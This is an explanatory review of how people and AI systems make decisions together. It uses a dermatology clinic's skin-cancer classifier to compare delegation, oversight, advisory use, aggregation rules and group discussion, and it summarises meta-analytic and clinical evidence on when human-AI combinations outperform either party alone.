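# How humans and AI systems make decisions together: models, mechanisms and evidence

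## What deciding together means, and how it differs from delegation and oversight

A decision is joint when its outcome depends on the judgments or actions of at least one person and at least one AI system. For example, a radiologist and an image classifier may each score the same scan, and a formula then combines the two scores into a diagnosis. A committee may argue with a large language model (an AI system, trained on text, that can read, write and converse) before voting. A human driver and a self-driving car may have to get past each other at a narrow junction without speaking. Research on such decisions goes by several names, including human-AI collaboration, human-AI teaming and hybrid intelligence, and draws on computer science, psychology and the study of organisations.

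In 1960 Joseph Licklider wrote of a "man-computer symbiosis" in which computers would extend human thinking as well as automate routine work. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces today's research back to that vision and finds that practice is still far from it, because in most systems a person validates, overrides or defers to the AI's recommendation. Whether that counts as deciding together depends on details that the word "collaboration" tends to obscure and that are easier to see in a single case.

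### One mole, five arrangements

A patient comes to a clinic with a dark, uneven mole. The clinic has a dermatologist and an AI system that classifies photographs of skin. The decision is whether to take a biopsy, which means cutting out tissue for laboratory testing. A biopsy of a harmless mole leaves a scar and causes some worry, while a missed melanoma can be fatal.

The clinic could delegate the decision by having staff act on whatever answer the system gives for the photograph. England's National Health Service (NHS) already does something close to this with DERM, a system from the London company Skin Analytics. DERM is used for a slightly different decision, which is whether a patient referred by a family doctor should stay on the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, describes the procedure in its announcement *AI skin cancer detection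 system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. Patients whose lesions DERM labels benign leave the pathway with written advice, and a dermatologist reviews the lesions it labels cancerous or pre-cancerous. In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East would start using DERM that autumn, extending it to another 9 million people. According to the company's own monitoring data, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers. It therefore labels roughly one cancer in fifty benign, and under full delegation no dermatologist reviews those cases.

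Under oversight, the AI still answers, but a clinician may inspect, stop or reverse the answer. DERM can also run this way, with what NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* calls a "second read". NHS England suggests that each new site consider starting with second reads and move to autonomous use once local staff have confidence in the procedure. For patients with black or brown skin, it wants second reads to continue throughout a three-year trial period, because skin cancer is rarer in these groups and fewer of DERM's cases so far come from them. The same clinic may therefore delegate some cases to DERM and oversee its answers in others.

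When the AI is an advisor, it gives a recommendation and the dermatologist makes the final choice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, analysed seven clinical studies with this design. In each, clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

The clinic could instead adopt an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns several judgments into one outcome. The dermatologist and the AI would judge the mole separately, and the rule would determine whether to biopsy it. Campagner and colleagues define two simple rules, "diagnostic skepticism", which requires both judgments to favor a biopsy, and "diagnostic alertness", which requires only one. The European HACID project applied a more elaborate version to medical diagnosis. According to CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence*, human experts and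 AI each contribute a solution independently, and the system aggregates them.

The choice of rule makes a large difference. According to NICE, 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 60 of 1,000 referred patients would have it. Suppose for simplicity that the dermatologist and the AI each recognise 80% of cancers and 80% of harmless lesions, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

- Either of them alone finds 48 cancers and orders 188 needless biopsies.
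- If both must say yes, the clinic finds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the cancers, about 38, and performs needless biopsies on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmless lesions, also about 38.
- If one yes is enough, it finds 96% of the cancers, about 58, at the price of about 338 needless biopsies.

Campagner and colleagues observe that the strict rule may have the highest accuracy when a disease is rare, and here it does, with 94% of decisions correct. But a clinic that never took a biopsy would also be right about 94% of these patients, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a rule.

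Finally, the dermatologist, a colleague, a nurse and the AI system could talk the case over. The nurse mentions that the mole has grown since spring, so the AI changes its estimate. The AI's remark about the mole's border makes the colleague look again. They may end with a plan that none of them started with, such as a new photograph in six weeks. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) treats this possibility as what separates a real exchange of information from what it calls reliance, where the output is always either the person's answer or the AI's.

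| Arrangement | Who forms a judgment on the mole | Whose judgment can change the outcome | Who adapts to whom | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to the AI | The AI | The AI's | Nobody | Nobody for this patient; the clinic can take the task back later |
| Oversight of the AI | The AI; the dermatologist only if the check requires it | The AI's, and the dermatologist's on stepping in | The dermatologist reacts to the AI | The dermatologist |
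| AI as advisor | Both | The dermatologist's directly; the AI's only through the dermatologist | The dermatologist to the AI | The dermatologist |
| Aggregation rule | Both, separately | Both, as far as the rule allows | Nobody | Nobody for this patient; the clinic can change the rule later |
| Group discussion | Every member, the AI included | Everyone's | Each to the others | Depends on how the group closes: a vote, a consensus, a senior doctor's last word |

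Agency, interaction and adaptation are the dimensions by which *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes such systems, and the columns apply them to one decision.

### Where the lines fall

The table suggests a test of whether the dermatologist and the AI decide together. If one had judged differently while the other's answer stayed the same, could the patient have left with a different result? In a joint decision, the answer is yes for both parties, at least for some moles. In delegation, it is yes for only one. Deferral, where an algorithm decides case by case whether the AI answers or passes the case to a person, divides the caseload but still leaves each case to one party, which is why Campagner and colleagues count it as delegation.

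Oversight is harder to distinguish from deciding together. An overseer can change the outcome only by interrupting, and can do so without an opinion about the mole, for example because the photograph is blurred. But an overseer who diagnoses every lesion from scratch is helping to decide. In DERM's second read, if the reader examines each lesion that DERM has labelled benign, a patient goes home only when both agree that the lesion is harmless, so the decision is joint. This follows the same logic as the rule under which one yes is enough, except that a yes leads to further assessment instead of biopsy. The remaining difference is that a second reader who already knows DERM's label may lean towards it. If the reader confirms every label without examining the lesion, the arrangement becomes delegation again.

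AI as advisor is a borderline case of deciding together. In principle it passes the test, since a recommendation can change what the dermatologist does, but only if the dermatologist lets it. Someone who ignores every recommendation decides alone, and someone who accepts every one has in effect delegated the decision. Campagner and colleagues report counts that show how much practice varies. When 12 radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with a simulated AI, they switched to its answer in 67 of 507 readings, or 13%. In a study of colorectal lesions, 21 endoscopists with a real AI tool switched in 1,367 of 2,572 disagreements, or 53%. Both studies used the same sequence of steps, yet the switching rate was about four times as high in the second. What people do after disagreeing with the AI is therefore better evidence of whose decision it was than the label "advisor".

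Other papers draw the boundary differently. One definition quoted in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* requires that people recognise the AI as a team member with a distinct role, which would exclude most advisory tools. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) distinguishes augmenting a person from collaborating with one by the nature of the interaction. Researchers can apply a test based on outcomes without asking people how they feel about the software, but such a test does not clearly classify the most common arrangement. Most of the evidence comes from settings that fit the title of a 2025 review of AI-assisted decision making, *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*.

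### Three kinds of shared goal

So far, the clinic's question has had a correct answer. The mole is either malignant or not, and a laboratory test can usually show which. Pooling judgments helps statistically with such questions because two parties who make different mistakes can cancel out some of each other's.

Choosing between the two biopsy rules is a different sort of problem. In the worked example, moving from the strict rule to the lenient one finds about 19 more cancers per thousand patients and adds about 301 needless biopsies, or about 16 for every extra cancer. Whether that is a good trade can't be settled by measurement. A patient who has lost a parent to melanoma, a surgeon with a full operating list and whoever pays for the operations may disagree about it while agreeing on every number. Nobody has made an error that averaging their wishes could correct. To settle on a policy,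 they need a procedure whose result the losing side can accept, such as deliberation, bargaining or a vote. Turchi and colleagues draw a similar contrast between well-defined problems like weather forecasting and contested ones like urban planning or the allocation of healthcare resources, and argue that the difference affects what kind of AI support is possible and appropriate.

Deciding together also requires coordination. Suppose a biopsy slot opens up at ten o'clock, and a nurse and the clinic's scheduling software each give it to a different suitable patient. Neither choice was mistaken and both served the same goal, but two people arrive for one slot. The nurse and the software could have avoided this if each had been able to predict the other's action, or if they had a convention about who fills which slots. More accurate judgments of the patients would not have helped.

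Many real decisions combine these goals. A hospital that buys a classifier needs correct answers from it, an agreed threshold for acting on them, and staff who coordinate their work with its output. A mechanism that works for one of these goals can be useless for another, so success in diagnosis is weak evidence that a mechanism will work in politics or teamwork.

### Better than whom?

Where a correct answer exists, researchers can test whether combining a person and an AI improves decisions, but the result depends on what they compare the combination with. Augmentation means the combination does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some studies call synergy, means it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity using loss, a measure of how far answers fall from the truth over a set of cases. The combination's loss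 must be lower than both the person's and the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds terms for the other outcomes: impairment, when assistance makes the person's decisions worse, and automation, when the AI should replace the person outright.

Two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show the difference between augmentation and complementarity. Medical professionals reading electrocardiograms were right 59% of the time at first and 66% after seeing a simulated AI's answer, which is augmentation. But the AI alone was right 70% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had always copied it. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists scored 77%, the AI 73% and the final decisions 80%, which narrowly achieves complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* argues that augmentation is an easy standard to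 meet because a person can do so by always following a sufficiently accurate AI, in which case it is unclear why the person is involved, except for legal and ethical reasons.

Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity has its own limitations. It is relative, so a poor doctor and a poor classifier can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Nobody can measure it until the correct answers are known, which is too late to help the patient being treated. It also ignores the resources used, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same whether it took ten seconds or an hour of the dermatologist's time.

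### Collective intelligence and the frameworks built on it

Much of the theory comes from research on groups of people, who were pooling votes and arguing over cases long before AI. Its central term is collective intelligence, a group's capacity to achieve what its members could not achieve separately. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish this from the "wisdom of crowds", the accuracy that comes from aggregating independent judgments with little or no interaction. By that distinction, the clinic's aggregation rule draws on the wisdom of crowds and its group discussion draws on collective intelligence, though Cui and Yasseri acknowledge that researchers disagree about the boundary.

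They also review evidence that human groups have a general ability that predicts their performance across many tasks. This ability correlates with how evenly members share speaking time and with their social sensitivity, but not strongly with their average intelligence or that of the most intelligent member. It is still a conjecture that something similar holds for hybrid groups, those with both human and AI members. If it does, adding a stronger model to the clinic's meeting would not be enough to improve its decisions.

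Cui and Yasseri propose picturing a hybrid group as a network with three layers, in which people and AI systems are the nodes. The physical layer contains tangible contact, the information layer contains the messages and data that pass between members, and the cognition layer contains remembering, sense-making and deciding. Events in one layer can set off events in another. For example, a nurse might hold the lens at a bad angle, so that the photograph comes out poorly, the AI returns a low risk score, and the dermatologist stops worrying. The scheme helps trace a failure like this back to its start, but it is hard to test because, as Cui and Yasseri acknowledge, the links in the cognition layer are difficult to determine. It also leaves open how to count the members. Several AI agents running on one language model might be several participants or only one, which matters when the group votes.

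Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, begin with functions rather than layers. In their complementarity framework, they treat reasoning, memory and attention as a group's basic processes and ask which parts of each suit people and which suit machines. For attention in the clinic, the AI would scan every incoming photograph without tiring and flag the odd ones, while the staff would look closely at the ambiguous cases. Memory includes old photographs and past diagnoses, as well as knowledge of who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. An AI system could record that a colleague has treated this rare tumour before, and people would check that the record is accurate and current. For reasoning, the AI would point out hidden assumptions and raise objections, while people would weigh the values at stake and bear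 the responsibility. A further process, meta-coordination, covers who holds which decision rights and when a case goes to someone more senior.

Such a framework is mainly useful for explaining how competent parties can fail together. Suppose the classifier was right about a melanoma and the dermatologist would have agreed, but the alert arrived among forty others and nobody opened it. A better classifier would not have prevented that failure of attention, nor would it have helped if the staff did not know about the colleague down the corridor. The two failures need different repairs, and nobody could tell them apart from a single accuracy figure for the clinic.

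The framework does not predict how much any repair would help. Gonzalez and colleagues present no data of their own, and they say that much of the existing evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. Ferrario and colleagues call the framework high-level, "neither formal nor prescriptive". Saying it isn't prescriptive is a little harsh, because Gonzalez and colleagues offer design principles, such as fixing goals and constraints early and setting confidence thresholds for passing a case to a person. But a clinic could follow all of these principles and still not know whether to use the AI as an advisor or to adopt an aggregation rule.

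Part of the framework is also a premise rather than a finding. Gonzalez and colleagues hold that people should sign off on consequential decisions and keep authority at critical junctures. The NHS, however, lets DERM discharge patients without a dermatologist's review. The framework leaves open whether a discharge is a critical juncture, though the melanoma DERM missed in one patient suggests that it is. If so, the NHS has accepted a trade-off that the framework rules out.

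Parts of this theory can be tested. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) builds a computational model of a group whose members infer what the others believe and update their own views by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The model accurately reproduced the decisions of human participants in an experiment, including how those decisions varied with task difficulty and with a participant's position in the communication network. The simulated agent also performed well when it received biased or wrong information. The paper proposes that an AI of this kind could make up for the limits of human memory, attention and reasoning within a team. Establishing this would require an experiment in which such an agent joins a group and the group's decisions improve, since matching human decisions does not show that the agent helps a team.

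## When a joint decision is better than either party's alone

People usually perform better with an AI system than without one, but on average the combination performs worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found this in *AutoAnalysis* by pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

The effects below are given as Hedges' g, which puts experiments with different scoring on one scale. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction because small samples exaggerate it. If doctors' scores on a diagnostic test have a standard deviation of 8 points and an AI tool raises their average by 4, g is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Human-AI combinations outperformed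 people working alone by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), so augmentation is common. They did worse than the better of the two parties, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), so there was no complementarity on average.

The negative figure, −0.35, is based on much less evidence. All 1,955 effect sizes compare the combination with people alone, but only 171, from 54 experiments, come from studies that also tested the AI alone, and those studies may be unusual in other ways. The −0.35 matters when the AI could decide alone, as in a clinic that could legally let it make diagnoses. If a doctor must sign every diagnosis, the relevant figure is 0.53.

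The same pattern had already appeared with older systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few of the experiments involved generative AI, and all of them tested the person alone, the AI alone and the combination. On average, combinations performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two parties (g = −0.23). The two reviews share almost no studies, so the newer one is close to an independent replication. The confidence intervals for −0.23 and the newer review's −0.35 overlap widely, so the difference is not evidence that combinations have got worse.

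Effects vary widely around these averages. In the newer review, about 93% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. For the older one, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effects on complementarity have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is nearly five times the average loss. Among 315 effect sizes for the accuracy of decisions, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning that the combination beat both parties. It is therefore hard to predict whether a system will work just from knowing that it combines a person with an AI.

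In the 2024 data, the best predictor of whether a combination beat both parties was which of them did better alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better party alone in tasks where people chose among options or gave a number (−0.27). They may have done better in tasks where people created something (0.19), though that estimate comes from 34 effect sizes and is not clearly different from zero.

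In the 2026 data, combinations also did better when the human and the AI did separate parts of the work (p = 0.031 for complementarity, p = 0.005 for augmentation). The 2024 review had only four such effect sizes, from three experiments with mixed results. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and together they reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote unaided. The newer finding is more substantial but still tentative, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

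AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review. They screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the figures. A checking agent built on another company's model re-examined 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The three researchers also checked 30 papers per stage, but describe this as a sanity check. Samples of this size give little information about how many eligible studies the agents missed. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Since peer review takes time, many of the AI models it covers are older than those people now use.

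The estimate of 0.53 may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The complementarity estimate shows no significant sign of this, but removing 8 outlying experiments out of 54 shrinks it from −0.35 to −0.20.

### Why disagreements decide the result

Suppose the dermatologist from the clinic is right about 70% of moles and the AI about 80%, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is mistaken. Four things can happen with each mole:

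- Both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases.
- Only the AI is right in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%.
- Only the dermatologist is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.
- Both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

When there are only two possible answers, the two parties disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which is 24% + 14% = 38% of cases. If the clinic accepts every shared answer, it gets 56% of all cases right from those answers alone. To match the AI's 80%, it needs another 24 percentage points, so whoever resolves the disagreements must be right in 24/38, or about 63%, of them. Tossing a coin would give 56% + 19% = 75%, better than the dermatologist and worse than the AI. Always picking the right side would give 94%, because the clinic would be wrong only when both parties were.

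A second person can settle the disagreements, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, but in most experiments the person who gave one of the two answers also makes the final decision. This helps explain why it matters so much who is better alone. If a dermatologist is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, a dermatologist who never switches to the AI's answer is right in only 14/38, or 37%, of the disagreements. To reach the 63% needed to match the AI alone, the dermatologist has to switch in many cases, mostly those where the AI is right. If the accuracies are swapped, the threshold is still 63%, but a dermatologist who never switches already meets it, and any switches that correct more errors than they introduce produce complementarity. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review. A moderate tendency to keep their own answers would be enough to produce the review's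 pattern of gains when the human is better and losses when the AI is.

A further reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

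If errors were independent in both tasks, the method above roughly estimates how often people chose correctly when only one party was right. With the hotel reviews, they would have chosen correctly about 60% of the time, but they needed 69% to match the more accurate party alone. With the birds, they would have chosen correctly about 86% of the time and needed only 61%. The required rate was a little lower for the birds, but most of the difference came from better choices, which supports the suggestion.

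### Errors that coincide

Independence is a generous assumption. A blurred photograph misleads both the dermatologist and the AI, and so does a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole. Error correlation measures how far two parties tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 when their errors are independent, and at 1 they would be wrong on exactly the same cases. If the dermatologist's error rate is *e*, the AI's is *f* and the correlation is *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

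*ef* + *r* × √(*e*(1 − *e*) × *f*(1 − *f*)).

For the dermatologist and the AI, *e* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2, so the square root is √(0.21 × 0.16), or about 0.183. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15.2%, of cases. The dermatologist is wrong in 30% of cases, so only the AI is right in 30 − 15.2 = 14.8%. The AI is wrong in 20%, so only the dermatologist is right in 20 − 15.2 = 4.8%.

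| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65.2% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 14.8% |
| Only the dermatologist right | 14% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15.2% |
| Cases of disagreement | 38% | about 20% |
| Disagreements to settle correctly to match the AI | 63% | about 75% |
| Accuracy if every disagreement is settled correctly | 94% | about 85% |

The correlation reduces the largest possible gain over the AI from 14 points to about 5. Achieving any gain also requires better judgment, because the AI is now right in three out of four disagreements. The dermatologist and the AI are each as accurate as before, so the problem can't be detected from their separate accuracy figures. At these accuracies the correlation can rise to about 0.76, where the dermatologist is wrong whenever the AI is, and choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI.

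*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for the correlation above which combining is pointless, but it holds only when both parties are barely better than chance. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. When the parties are equally accurate, the arithmetic above sets no cut-off short of complete overlap, because the bar is 50% at any correlation. A higher correlation only reduces the number of disagreements from which to gain.

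Error correlation matters even more when nobody knows how good the AI is, as often happens with a new model or a new use. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a forecaster who can see how often the AI agrees with their own forecasts but has little evidence of how often it is right. They ask when some rule for using the AI's forecasts is guaranteed to reduce the forecaster's average squared error. This tests augmentation rather than the complementarity named in the title, because they compare the result only with the forecaster working alone.

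If the forecaster knew exactly how both sets of forecasts relate to the truth, any information in the AI's forecasts that their own lacked would help. Without that knowledge, a guarantee requires that

*γ* < *δ* × (the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise).

Here *γ* is the largest covariance that the forecaster considers possible between the two parties' errors, and *δ* is the smallest between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition holds as long as the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative. If the errors are positively correlated, it holds only when the AI's forecasts are good enough or the human's are noisy enough. When an expert's forecasts contain little noise, the condition allows almost no positive covariance between the errors. The people most often guaranteed a benefit are therefore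 those with noisy forecasts, whom the AI might as well replace.

Byun and Wilder measured how strongly the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025, correlate with people's errors. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was 0.96, and adding the model's forecasts to recalibrated human ones did not improve them. Some of this correlation probably comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who independently give 60% to an event that doesn't happen make the same error, even though neither has a blind spot. When people and models predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining their predictions cut the squared error by about 3%.

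Prompting the model to reason differently from people helped only a little. Instructions to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.50. On the survey experiments, they lowered it to −0.34 and raised the gain to about 6%. No other prompt produced a negative correlation. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models to supply what people lack.

People can easily overlook such correlations, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Two matching answers feel like strong confirmation even when both come from the same misleading cue.

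### What a combining rule has to know

A clinic could try to avoid the problem of human judgment by adopting a fixed rule. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show what such a rule needs. They divide cases into types within which the human and the algorithm each have a constant average loss, and assume that the combination's loss for every type lies between the two. The combination's loss is then a weighted average of theirs, with a weight *w* on the human's loss that may vary by type.

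Complementarity is impossible if the weight is the same for every type of case. The combination's overall loss is then *w* times the human's plus (1 − *w*) times the algorithm's, and a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. Complementarity is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case, since mixing in the weaker party never helps. Under these assumptions, human input may still improve on an AI that is better on average, but only if people are better on at least one type of case.

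In one example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient. The doctors are off by 1.15 grades on the first type and 0.35 on the second, while the algorithm is off by 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. If the doctors' grades get a quarter of the weight on the first type and three quarters on the second, the combined grade is off by 0.45 on average, which is less than either party alone.

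If the differences are smaller, with the doctors off by 1 and 0.5 on the two types and the algorithm by 0.35 and 0.65, both averages stay the same. The same weights now give an average error of 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctors instead rely on themselves mainly where they are weak, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average error is 0.79, worse than either the doctors or the algorithm alone.

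For the case where the algorithm is better on average, Donahue and colleagues reduce all of this to one condition. Write *H* and *A* for the average losses of the human and the algorithm, and *h* and *a* for their losses on a given type of case. The combination beats both parties exactly when

(*H* − *A*) × (average *w*) < Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*).

The left side is the loss from giving the weaker party any weight. The right side is the covariance between the weight on the human and the human's advantage, which is large when people have more influence in the cases where they are better than the algorithm. In the successful example, the loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the improvement over the algorithm. With the smaller differences between types, the covariance falls to 0.1, which is less than the loss of 0.125.

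Under this condition, a combination that beats both parties cannot improve on the doctors for every type of case, because the algorithm would have to be better than the doctors on every type, and complementarity is then impossible. In the successful example, the average error for patients of the type the doctors find easy rises from 0.35 grades to 0.46. If the types correspond to ethnic groups or age groups, the improvement for one group comes with larger errors for the other.

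These results concern rules whose loss lies between the two parties' losses. This condition holds when a rule chooses one party's answer, but it need not hold when a rule averages their numerical estimates. If the dermatologist estimates a mole's size at 12 millimetres, the AI estimates 8 and the true size is 10, the average is correct although both parties were off by 2. A fixed weight can therefore achieve complementarity for numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

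*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that the clinic can guarantee very little if it uses only each party's confidence to decide which to believe. The theorem assumes that both parties state calibrated probabilities, so that exactly a quarter of the moles to which the dermatologist gives a 25% chance of melanoma are melanomas. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no. The paper sets a very low standard for the rule, which is that it must never be less accurate than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. The only rules that meet this standard always follow the same party, except possibly when the other party is completely certain.

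A small example modeled on their proof shows how this can happen. Eighteen patients come to the clinic, and four of them have melanoma.

| Patients | Dermatologist's probability | AI's probability | Truth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 67% | Melanoma | 46% |
| 2 | 67% | 25% | Melanoma | 46% |
| 6 | 25% | 0% | Harmless | 13% |
| 6 | 0% | 25% | Harmless | 13% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% | Harmless | 33% |
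| 1 | 0% | 67% | Harmless | 33% |

Both parties are calibrated. The dermatologist gives eight patients a 25% chance of melanoma, and two of them have it, and gives three patients a 67% chance, and two of them have it. If the dermatologist acts alone and orders a biopsy whenever the probability is above 50%, they miss two melanomas and order one needless biopsy, three errors in total. The AI alone also makes three errors. But averaging the two probabilities never gives more than 46%, so that rule misses all four melanomas. Following the more confident party also misses all four, because 25% is further from 50% than 67% is.

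Yet the two sets of probabilities together are enough to identify every melanoma, because the patients who have it are exactly those for whom both parties see some risk. A clinic that had recorded the outcome after each pair of answers could get all 18 right. Calibration measures how often each party is right, but not how often it is right when the other party disagrees.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this limit. The first is to assume that the two parties err independently, as classic results about majority votes do, but nobody can guarantee this for a person and an AI. The second is to use data on how the two parties' answers and the truth vary together. Methods for routing cases between people and AI learn from such data. The exception for certainty also suggests a modest design in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Being 95%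 sure isn't enough for the guarantee, because that figure may be far off among the cases where the other party disagrees.

The theorem shows that, in the worst case, any such rule fails for some collection of patients, but it doesn't establish how common such collections are. It also scores answers only as right or wrong. Under squared error, averaging the two probabilities does guarantee a result no worse than the weaker party's. The theorem is therefore a good reason to test simple rules on local cases before relying on them, but it is no reason to avoid them.

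### Mutual correction in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues count who was right before and after each decision, without assuming anything about how the parties reach their answers or how those answers are combined. If the final answer always matches the human and the AI when they agree, the combination beats the AI exactly when the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than they overrule its right ones. The researchers call this condition Human Correction. The combination beats the human exactly when the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one more often than from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which they call Algorithmic Correction. Complementarity requires both conditions.

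This is closer to an accounting identity than to a prediction, but it is useful because a hospital that knows the correct diagnoses can check it from records of initial and final answers. Human Correction is the 63% threshold in different units. When the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction is the only condition the hospital needs to check, because the other follows from it.

We can compare the bar with what clinicians did in the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The last three columns of the table follow from the counts in Campagner and colleagues' paper.

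| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Disagreements settled correctly | Share needed to match the better party | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% | 0.04 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% | 0.35 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% | 0.16 |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% | 0.37 |
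| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% | 0.01 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% | 0.13 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 0.36 |

Complementarity appeared in the last three studies, and in all three the clinicians on their own were slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better on its own and the final decisions were worse than the AI's, though only slightly for small bowel lesions. The 2024 review found the same pattern. Error correlation does not distinguish the successes from the failures. It was almost zero for the knee scans, where the combination failed, and 0.36 for the colorectal lesions, where it succeeded. Low correlation makes a gain possible, but in these studies the result depended on how clinicians used that opportunity.

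Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can discourage people from looking for its mistakes, so that they stop supplying the corrections on which complementarity depends. Their own counts fit better with clinicians deferring too little. Across the four failures, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 86% of cases and switched to the AI's in 169. Human Correction failed because clinicians who had been wrong when the AI was right also kept their answer in two thirds of cases, 1,339 in all. A design that made them more sceptical of the AI could easily have made the results worse.

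Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have encouraged this. The AI was also simulated in all four failures, while the two largest gains, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, came with real tools. A real tool's mistakes may have visible causes, such as a poor image, that a clinician can learn to recognise. This is only a guess, because there are just seven studies and they differ in many other ways. In three of the studies, the counts exceed the number of readers multiplied by the number of cases, perhaps because people read some cases more than once.

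The spinal X-rays are an exception to the simple version of the theory. In 26 of 288 readings, the clinician and the AI had given the same answer, but the final answer was different. These changes turned 16 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, a net loss of 6. The paper's general condition allows for such a loss if the net gain from each kind of correction is larger. Here there were 36 more rightful overrulings than wrongful ones, and 33 more rightful switches than wrongful ones.

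The ulcerative colitis study shows that people can reach complementarity, a joint result better than either party's alone, without using advice especially well. When clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. They still reached complementarity because they performed better than the AI to begin with and rarely abandoned a correct answer.

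### Learning when to switch

People need to learn where the AI tends to be wrong to settle more disagreements correctly, but most experiments gave them no chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback. Participants could see when they disagreed with the AI, but not who was right. They therefore lacked the joint information that a reliable rule needs, according to Peng and colleagues' theorem.

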